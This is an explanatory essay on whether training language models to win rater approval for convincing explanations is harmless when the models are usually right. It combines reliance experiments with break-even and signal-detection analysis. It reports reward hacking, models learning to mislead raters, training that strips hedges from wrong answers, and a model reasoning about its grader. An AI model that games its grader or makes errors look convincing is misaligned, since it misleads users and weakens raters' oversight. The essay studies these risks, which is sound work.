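# Whether rewarding AI models for convincing explanations is harmless when the models are usually right

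## How models come to be rewarded for convincing explanations

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools, partly by having people or other AI models score their responses. Training then makes text like the high-scoring responses more common. A typical response contains an answer and an explanation, meaning any text the model gives to support the answer. Someone who scores the two together may reward an explanation for being convincing, or likely to make a reader believe the answer, whether or not the answer is right. People disagree about how much this matters when the models are usually right.

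### From approval to reward

Approval plays no part in the early stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example responses written by people to teach it to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why a further stage follows. Good examples are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct response to imitate. People often find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such comparisons.

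The process starts with a rater, a person who compares two model responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. These judgements are then used in training. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named only Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second response. The preference alone does not show whether the rater knew the right name or liked the fuller and more careful reply.

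Developers next fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. It is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

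Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards under which the raters' actual choices are most probable. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model, which, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, means raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, so the quantity to maximise is

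expected reward − τ × (divergence from the earlier model)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the exact optimum, the odds that the model writes A rather than B equal the earlier model's odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model. Suppose raters prefer one style of response 60 times in 100, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With τ at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the earlier model's odds of using that style by 1.5^10, or about 58. Real training only approximates the optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

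Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use a judge, an AI model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. This is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In Constitutional AI, an influential early version, a model picks the better of two responses, and its choices replace human ones. A judge can also supply the reward directly. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded each response against a list of yes-or-no criteria, about seven on average, and the resulting score served as the reward. The judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that such methods depend on the quality of the criteria. A judge can also have its own biases.

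For some tasks, the reward need not depend on anyone's approval. A program can run code against tests, or compare a mathematical answer with the known one, and base the reward on the result. Liu and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a complement to approval. These rewards work only where a program can check the output, and they leave out broader aims such as helpfulness and tone.

Developers in 2026 use a mixture of human and automated grading. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and that the grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a fixed rule. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra included changes to grading during reinforcement learning. Models sometimes reason explicitly about the grader. At the start of reinforcement learning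 for Mythos 5.1, most of the longer programming episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned, though Anthropic does not think the model was gaming the grader in most of these episodes.

### Where the explanation enters

A reward from a rater or a judge is a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. The first is whether the output is correct, which takes experts without a time limit to establish and so costs too much for large-scale training. The second is the judgment of an ordinary person with limited time. The third is the reward used in training, typically an automatic imitation of that person's judgment. An output can do well on the second and third and still be wrong.

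Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given, without doing the intended task better. It can happen even when a reward model predicts raters' choices well on average. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of text that were rare or absent in the original comparisons. Long-winded and repetitive responses are familiar results. Much of this is easy to spot, and Wen and colleagues argue that this limits the damage, because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad. They worry more about text that exploits human weaknesses, because it would work on users as well as raters.

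This can easily happen with explanations, because the rater usually reads the answer and explanation as one piece of text and gives one verdict on the whole. Approval will tend to follow correctness if the rater can check the answer, but otherwise it has to depend on what is visible on the page, such as fluency, confidence and apparent evidence. Even careful raters can be unable to check. In the question-answering part of the study by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer and its argument about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which alone takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Anyone with so little time will look up a few points in the passage and rely on the argument for the rest.

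If raters approve convincing explanations somewhat more often than unconvincing ones in the cases they cannot check, training rewards models for being convincing, even when no developer wants persuasive text.

### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation can be convincing, correct, checkable or faithful, and it can have some of these properties without having all of them. One example is the question of whether 391 is prime. It is not, because 17 × 23 = 391.

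- **Convincing.** A model replies that 391 is prime because it is odd, does not end in 5, and has digits that do not add up to a multiple of three. All three statements are true and many readers would accept the conclusion, which is wrong.
- **Correct.** The statements are true and the answer follows from them, as in "391 is not prime, because 17 divides it". The reply "391 is not prime, because 13 divides it" arrives at the right answer through a false statement.
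- **Checkable.** "17 × 23 = 391" gives the reader a multiplication to do. "Mathematical tables list 391 as composite" is just as true, but a reader without the tables can do nothing with it.
- **Faithful.** The explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose the user had written "I'm fairly sure 391 isn't prime", and the model agreed for that reason and added the factorisation afterwards. Its explanation would be convincing, correct and checkable, and still unfaithful.

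Checkability matters because it makes an answer easier to verify, that is, to check against something other than the explanation offered for it. Outside arithmetic, that usually requires sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system in which users could open two evidence documents beside the AI's verdict.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "plausibility" for how coherent, understandable and convincing an explanation appears to people, and warns that a persuasive explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the process behind the model's output. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe that process directly. One common test inserts a word into the prompt and, if the word changes the model's answer, checks whether the explanation mentions it.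 Sun finds that training a model to do better on one such measure does not reliably improve its results on others, so a claim of faithfulness always depends on the test used.

Rater approval doesn't reward the four properties equally, because some are easier to judge than others. Raters know at once whether an explanation has convinced them, and they can often see whether it offers anything to check. They can tell whether it is correct only if they check it or already know the subject, and they have almost no way of telling whether it is faithful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering quiz questions together, found that the features of explanations that predicted correctness differed from the ones people trusted, so rewarding convincing explanations is not the same as rewarding correct ones.

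### Four outcomes for a user

After training, the explanations reach users, who accept an answer if they believe it or act on it, and otherwise reject it. Since the answer can be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. The percentages below come from an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged whether used cars were overpriced with the help of AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They are shares of all decisions made by the 60 participants who saw the advice without an explanation.

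| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Correct acceptance: 50.8% | Underreliance: 24.2% |
| **Wrong answer** | Overreliance: 14.1% | Correct rejection: 10.9% |

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), both use the terms this way. Usage varies a little elsewhere. *AI, Take the Wheel*, for instance, counts overreliance only when people who were initially right switch to wrong advice. There is a more basic disagreement about whether to grade users by outcomes at all. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out an alternative in which users rely appropriately if they accept advice whenever the AI is likely to do better than they would alone, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

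Discrimination is how much more often a reader accepts right answers than wrong ones. The car buyers accepted 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, so their discrimination was about 12 percentage points. A reader who accepts everything or rejects everything has a discrimination of zero.

A single overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether people are accepting right answers or wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's decisions are 100% correct if they reject only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% correct if they reject only right ones. Acceptance therefore needs to be reported separately for right and wrong answers.

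Rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one may also do different amounts of harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* argues, however, that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance and that researchers have neglected it.

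### The two views

On one view, rewarding convincing explanations is mostly harmless and often useful. When a model is usually right, most of the answers that users reject may well be correct, as they were for the car buyers. An explanation that persuades people to accept more answers would then prevent more mistakes than it causes, and would help overall as long as the mistakes it causes are not too serious.

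The other view is that rewarding convincing explanations can hide errors. Wrong answers more often contain warning signs, such as a hedge, a gap or an odd step. Raters who cannot check an answer tend to mark it down for these signs, so training removes the signs and can leave the errors in place. Users then accept a larger share of the wrong answers, however rare those have become, because the signs that would have alerted them are gone.

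## The argument that it is harmless, and when it holds

The view that rewarding convincing explanations is mostly harmless rests on five premises:

1. The model's answers are mostly right.
2. Users turn down many right answers, and it costs them something when they do.
3. Convincing explanations raise acceptance of right answers by enough to outweigh any rise for wrong ones.
4. Training on approval does not make the model less accurate.
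5. The errors that remain are cheap, or somebody else catches them.

The argument depends on the premise that users turn down some right answers, because people who already accept every right answer have nothing to gain from persuasion. There is good evidence for this premise. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person saw 30 statements, with an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The economists had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 90% of the statements with an estimate of 90% were true. When the AI was fairly sure, with an estimate below 33% or above 69%, people were right less often than they would have been if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely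 false, 29% were true.

The same experiment suggests a limit, because people's own judgement was useful when the AI was unsure. They were right 62% of the time on statements where the AI's estimate was 50%. Ignoring good advice also lowered overall accuracy only modestly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that letting the AI settle the cases it was sure of would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 75.1%.

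The argument also assumes that training changes how convincing answers are but not how accurate they are. If a model became more persuasive and slightly less accurate, users would accept more of its answers, and a larger share of them would be wrong. The argument further assumes that an accepted mistake is usually caught before it does much harm, as when a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion and the tests fail ten minutes later.

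### The opposing argument

An opponent can grant that the model is mostly right, and even that training leaves its accuracy where it was. The worry is about what happens to the answers that are wrong:

1. Users cannot check most answers, so their protection against wrong ones lies largely in warning signs.
2. Raters who cannot check an answer give it a lower score when it has such signs.
3. Training therefore makes the signs rarer.
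4. An error that raters cannot see does not lower the score, so training gives the model no reason to stop making it.
5. Wrong answers come to look more like right ones, and users accept more of them.

Suppose someone asks a model how long they have to file an appeal, and the true answer is 14 days. One reply is "30 days, though this may be different for tax cases", and another is just "30 days". A rater who knew the law would reject both, but one who doesn't may well prefer the shorter reply because it sounds more certain. Training on that choice removes the hedge, which might have led a user to look up the rule, without correcting the number.

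*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) makes a similar point about training models on their written reasoning. It compares such models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching. A model may likewise get better at the kind of explanation that "makes a human evaluator nod" without revealing more about how it reached its answer. This argument from analogy establishes a risk but not how large it is.

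Raters seem to miss errors in well-presented text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators had trouble detecting logical contradictions in model answers. Fluent, well-structured responses made them more likely to fill in gaps themselves or to treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. They also tended to skim and look for keywords. The evidence comes from their scores and comments, so it shows how errors get through better than it shows how often they do.

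The opposing argument also has a weakness, because a hedge protects users only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model attaches "please consult a professional" to every answer, the hedge gives no warning of errors and may put people off good answers, so removing it is a gain. The disagreement is therefore partly about how informative hedges and other warning signs were before training removed them.

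### The break-even condition

Both sides' main observations can be true. Convincing explanations can lead users to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether this helps overall depends on how many there are of each and how much users gain or lose by accepting them.

Let p be the model's accuracy. Persuasion raises the acceptance rate for right answers by ΔR and the rate for wrong answers by ΔW. An accepted right answer brings a gain G, an accepted wrong answer brings a loss L, and for now a rejected answer is worth zero. Out of all the answers, a share p × ΔR are right ones that users newly accept, and a share (1 − p) × ΔW are wrong ones that they newly accept. The extra acceptance helps when

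p × ΔR × G > (1 − p) × ΔW × L

Dividing both sides by G gives a limit on the stakes ratio L/G, which is the loss from accepting one wrong answer divided by the gain from accepting one right answer. Persuasion helps if

L/G < [p / (1 − p)] × [ΔR / ΔW]

Here p/(1 − p) is the odds that an answer is right, and ΔR/ΔW compares how strongly persuasion acts on right and wrong answers.

In an invented case that is unfavourable to persuasion, acceptance of right answers rises from 80% to 95%, while acceptance of wrong answers doubles from 40% to 80%. The table shows the effect at different levels of accuracy.

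| Model's accuracy | Extra right answers accepted, per 10,000 answers | Extra wrong answers accepted, per 10,000 answers | Break-even stakes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,050 | 1,200 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1,350 | 400 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 1,485 | 40 | 37 |

At 70% accuracy, persuasion does harm on balance even if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good. At 99% accuracy, it helps unless a wrong answer does more than 37 times as much harm as a right one does good. That margin is comfortable for a film recommendation but may be far too small for the dose of a dangerous drug.

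The table supports the harmless view in one respect, because the break-even ratio rises much faster than accuracy. When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the odds that the model is right go from 9:1 to 99:1, which makes the break-even ratio 11 times as high if ΔR and ΔW stay the same.

They may not stay the same, though, because acceptance cannot go above 100%. Suppose users of a model that is 99% accurate already accept 98% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If persuasion makes them accept every answer, ΔR is 2 points and ΔW is 40. The break-even ratio is then about 5, well below 37. People who already trust a good model accept nearly all of its right answers, so persuading them further mostly risks making them accept more of its wrong ones.

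The conclusion also depends heavily on the remaining premises. In the invented case, the break-even ratio is 3.4 at 90% accuracy, but it drops to about 2.1 if the same training lowers accuracy to 88%. If accuracy stays at 90% but a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, persuasion can still help if other people catch more than about two-thirds of the wrong answers that users accept before those answers do any harm. But a colleague who reviews the work by reading the same explanation may miss the same errors.

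### Users with an answer of their own

Counting a rejected answer as zero makes sense if the user then does nothing, as when someone ignores a share tip. More often, people rely on their own judgement instead, which may be worse than the model's.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives an example from the days of expert systems. An aid is right 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. Considering the advice takes time, so the user gets only 40% of the remaining problems right. Overall accuracy is 55%, lower than the 60% the user would get by ignoring the aid.

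If the user instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%. This user has a real ability to tell right advice from wrong, but would still do better by accepting everything, which gives 70%. An explanation that persuaded the user to accept everything would therefore help somewhat. It would also prevent a larger improvement, because accuracy would reach 88% if the user and the model made their mistakes independently and the user always knew which of them to believe.

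The break-even condition can take the user's own answer into account. Consider only the answers that persuasion moves from rejected to accepted. Let q be the share of them that are right, and let a be the share of the same questions that the user would have got right alone. Let c be the cost of the effort of working out an answer. Accepting is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, while going it alone is worth aG − (1 − a)L − c. Extra acceptance therefore helps when

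q > a − c / (G + L)

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues derive the same threshold for a user deciding whether to accept a single recommendation, with the AI's confidence in place of q. In one of their examples, a right decision earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and solving the problem alone deducts half a point for the effort. Even a user who never makes mistakes should accept any recommendation with at least 75% confidence, because the effort saved is worth the risk. If a wrong decision lost 99 points, the threshold would be 99.5%.

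When the effort involved is small, persuasion helps whenever q > a, regardless of the stakes. The user's own mistakes do as much harm as the model's, so all that matters is who is right more often on these particular questions. In the invented case, q is about 47% when the model is 70% accurate, 77% when it is 90% accurate and 97% when it is 99% accurate. At 90% accuracy, persuasion helps people who would get fewer than 77% of those questions right without it. The stakes ratio matters again when the user's alternative is cautious, such as waiting or asking a doctor, because rejecting a wrong answer then avoids the large loss.

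When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so accuracy changes by p × ΔR − (1 − p) × ΔW, where p is how often the AI is right and ΔR and ΔW are the changes in acceptance of right and wrong advice. The car buyers studied by Mishra and colleagues fit this formula exactly. The version with the most explanation raised acceptance by 9.6 points for right advice and 8.4 points for wrong advice. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, the buyers' decisions became 5.1 points more accurate. Mishra and colleagues note that the same shift could reduce accuracy if people were more reliable than the AI.

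*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, and they include both situations. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so taking more of its advice would have helped, even though people were poor at telling when it was wrong. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time alone, against 84% for the AI, and had little to gain from deferring to it more often.

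Newer models strengthen the case for accepting the AI's answers, at least for some tasks. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimated that even the best division of labour between people and AI would do only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything.

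### Answers that were in doubt

Persuasion only changes what happens to answers that users would otherwise have doubted, and the model's accuracy on these may be very different from its overall accuracy. Using overall accuracy in place of q can therefore be misleading. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it gives odds of 19 to 1 that an answer is correct, which makes almost any increase in acceptance look worthwhile.

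Suppose that 95 of a model's 100 answers are right. Users accept 90 of the right answers without hesitation and doubt the other ten answers, of which five are right and five are wrong. If convincing explanations overcome every doubt, users accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones. The explanations then break even when accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Judging by the model's overall accuracy would instead put the break-even point at 19 times as much harm as good.

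The formula gives the same result when the correct numbers are used. Acceptance of right answers has risen from 90 out of 95 to all of them, or about 5 points, while acceptance of wrong answers has risen from 0% to 100%. People are misled when they assume that ΔR and ΔW must be about equal, which would be true if users doubted answers at random. The better users are at doubting wrong answers, the further q falls below the model's average accuracy, and the less worthwhile it is to persuade them.

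A more accurate model also does not necessarily improve the trade-off. If accuracy rises to 99% and users doubt only two answers in 100, one right and one wrong, the break-even ratio is still 1. Persuasion adds fewer acceptances of wrong answers, but also fewer of right ones.

In the datasets collected by Berger and colleagues, the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of those where it disagreed with people's own judgement. Disputes where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and disputes where it was wrong made up 13%. People changed their minds in 34% of the disputes where the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong.

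These averages suggest that if the AI had persuaded people in every dispute, they would have corrected roughly 14 decisions in every 100 and spoiled roughly 10. That is still a net gain, which is consistent with the harmless view, but the ratio of corrected to spoiled decisions is only about 1.3 to 1, whereas the AI's overall accuracy would have suggested more than 3 to 1. The gain could easily disappear in a task where one kind of mistake was somewhat worse than the other.

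Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance only on cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person is relying on the AI. The researchers compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of what can be known about each case. This decision-maker need not follow the AI as often as it is right on average.

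### Accepting more answers or telling them apart less well

A convincing explanation could raise the acceptance of wrong answers either by making readers more willing to accept answers in general or by making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The break-even formula uses only the resulting acceptances, so it cannot distinguish between these two effects.

A measure of overall accuracy also cannot show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) warns that explanations may improve decisions solely by making people follow the AI more often. The journal version, *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, calculates this effect for choices between two options. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their accuracy rises linearly as they accept more of it. Every 10 percentage points of extra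 acceptance add 4 points of accuracy when the AI is right 70% of the time, and 8 points when it is right 90% of the time. Their accuracy can never exceed the AI's own, which they reach by accepting everything.

Schoeffer and colleagues also compare two hypothetical explanations for the AI that is right 70% of the time. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people go from accepting 50% of the advice to accepting 30%, all of it correct. With the second, they accept 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the two explanations equally good.

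Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, can separate a reader's willingness to accept answers from their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues build on their approach. The theory assumes here that every answer gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. The reader accepts any answer that seems sounder than some cut-off.

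The distance between the groups measures the reader's ability to discriminate, and is usually written d′ ("d-prime"). If R and W are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A second number, c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)], describes the cut-off. It is positive for a reader who tends to reject answers and negative for one who tends to accept them.

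In the invented case, readers' acceptance rate rose from 80% to 95% for right answers and from 40% to 80% for wrong ones. The middle row below shows what the rates would have been if readers had done nothing but lower their cut-off for accepting an answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.1 |
| Lower cut-off only | 95% | 71% | 24 points | 1.1 |
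| Lower cut-off and weaker warning signs | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.8 |

Of the 40-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers, 31 points come from readers becoming more willing to accept answers in general, and 9 come from readers becoming less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Either change shrinks the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that warning signs have gone. Showing that requires d′ or a similar measure.

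The harmless view is easiest to defend when persuasion only lowers people's threshold for accepting the AI's answer and they were too cautious to begin with. The averages from Berger and colleagues suggest that many were. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates correspond to a criterion (c) of about 0.6, which is cautious, and a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, which is low. The opposing argument is that persuasion makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Guo and colleagues similarly divide the payoff that people miss into a loss from following the AI too much or too little and a loss from following it in the wrong cases.

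If explanations have only made readers too willing to accept answers, a reminder to be careful could reverse the effect, but it cannot bring back warning signs that are missing from the explanations. If the readers in the table's last row became more cautious and went back to accepting 80% of right answers, as they did at the start, their d′ of 0.8 means they would still accept about 52% of wrong ones, compared with 40% before. To get back to 40%, they would have to reject more right answers than they did at the start.

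## What convincing explanations do to readers' decisions

The view that rewarding convincing explanations is harmless assumes that people sometimes reject right answers, and experiments support this. Convincing explanations change readers' minds mainly when the answer is right in some tasks, but not in others. The difference seems to depend on whether readers can check the explanation themselves.

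### Right answers that people turn down

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants looked at a student's grades and background, gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when they had started out wrong and the AI was right, and 34% of the time when they had started out right and the AI was wrong.

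Refusing some of the AI's suggestions barely lowered people's accuracy, because refusing wrong suggestions nearly made up for refusing right ones. People were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestions. If they had followed every suggestion, they would have been right about 73% of the time.

Persuasion could have helped more in the ten datasets collected by Berger and colleagues, where people usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them. The researchers compared giving people the AI's advice with having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle any disagreement between the first person and the AI. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it in 71% of disagreements, about twice as often as people changed their minds when given its advice. The comparison is imperfect because the first person had by definition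 got the case wrong, but it suggests that people are attached to their first answers. This attachment also protects them from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, far less often than people who were given its advice did. An explanation persuasive enough to overcome the attachment would also remove this protection.

Across all versions of the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had initially been right. The teams relied heavily on agreement between AIs. They switched to the right answer 82% of the time when two AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time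 when just one did. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the share of teams that gave up a right answer rose above 10%.

However, people do not always resist advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Those with access to AI advice almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up right answers for confident wrong ones. Paying for accuracy only partly solved the problem. Although people who already have an opinion often rely too little on advice, those who are unsure may accept almost any advice.

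### Neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive wording leads to better decisions. Half of their 320 participants judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course, and the other half judged whether people in a US census dataset earned more than a certain income. Each participant made 20 judgements, aided by GPT-4o predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time, and learned after each judgement whether it was correct.

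A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also read an explanation, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, depending on the group. The explanations were of similar length in all three styles and appeared word by word so that people would be less likely to skip them.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not change detectably (p = 0.44). Reliance on the AI rose, most clearly with neutral explanations (p = 0.03 compared with predictions alone). The rise was weaker for the persuasive style (p just under 0.09) and tapered off for the extremely persuasive style. Having an explanation at all seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative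 language, which may have put readers off. People also took much longer to decide after reading them.

To find out why relying more on the AI had not made people's decisions more accurate, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions in an unplanned analysis. With predictions alone, people followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People therefore appear to have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. About 30% of participants who saw predictions alone or neutral explanations outperformed the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read either persuasive style, but this difference was not statistically significant.

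The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. At 70% accuracy, a rise of 5 percentage points in the acceptance of both right and wrong predictions would make decisions only 2 points more accurate, and an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily have missed an effect of that size. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. The results are consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm, but not with persuasion working mainly on right answers.

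### The used-car experiment and the break-even condition

The results from Mishra and colleagues are more favourable to explanations, and precise enough to use in the break-even condition. Their 240 participants each judged 16 used-car listings with advice from GPT-5.1 and received no feedback. Half also read an explanation of the advice. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them (p = 0.007). They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515).

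In the terms of the break-even condition, ΔR is 4.7 points and ΔW is 2.3 points. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the odds that its advice was right were 3 to 1:

break-even stakes ratio = 3 × (4.7 / 2.3) ≈ 6

The explanations therefore helped unless the harm from accepting wrong advice was more than about six times the benefit from accepting right advice. If every misjudged price does the same harm, the stakes ratio is 1, and the explanations were clearly worthwhile because they made decisions 2.9 points more accurate.

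The figure of six is very uncertain because it comes from dividing by a small number that the study measured imprecisely. Calculating back from the 95% confidence interval, we find that the true change in acceptance of wrong advice could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. If acceptance fell, the explanations helped at any stakes. If it rose by 8 points and ΔR stayed at 4.7, the break-even ratio would be below 2. The experiment also did not establish that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently (p = 0.40). If the two effects were equal, the ratio would be 3. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

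Another part of the experiment shows that an uninformative detail can be convincing. Half of the participants also saw separate AI verdicts on the photographs and on the car's specifications. These verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%, which gives a break-even ratio of about 2.4. The effect came entirely from listings where the two verdicts agreed, on which participants overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%.

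The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. A written explanation that gives several reasons might well have a similar effect.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

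Readers may also become more confident in an explanation without getting better at judging it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam-style or trivia questions. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

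The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which readers could not see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for readers and about 1 for the models. The models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations left most of it out.

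In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", without reasons. People were more confident after longer explanations but no better at recognising right answers. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference too small to mean much.

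When the model wrote that it was not sure, on the other hand, readers were less confident, as they should be. The researchers then simulated a model that hedges when it has reason to, by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy. Hedges that match the model's confidence can therefore warn readers, as the opposing argument assumes.

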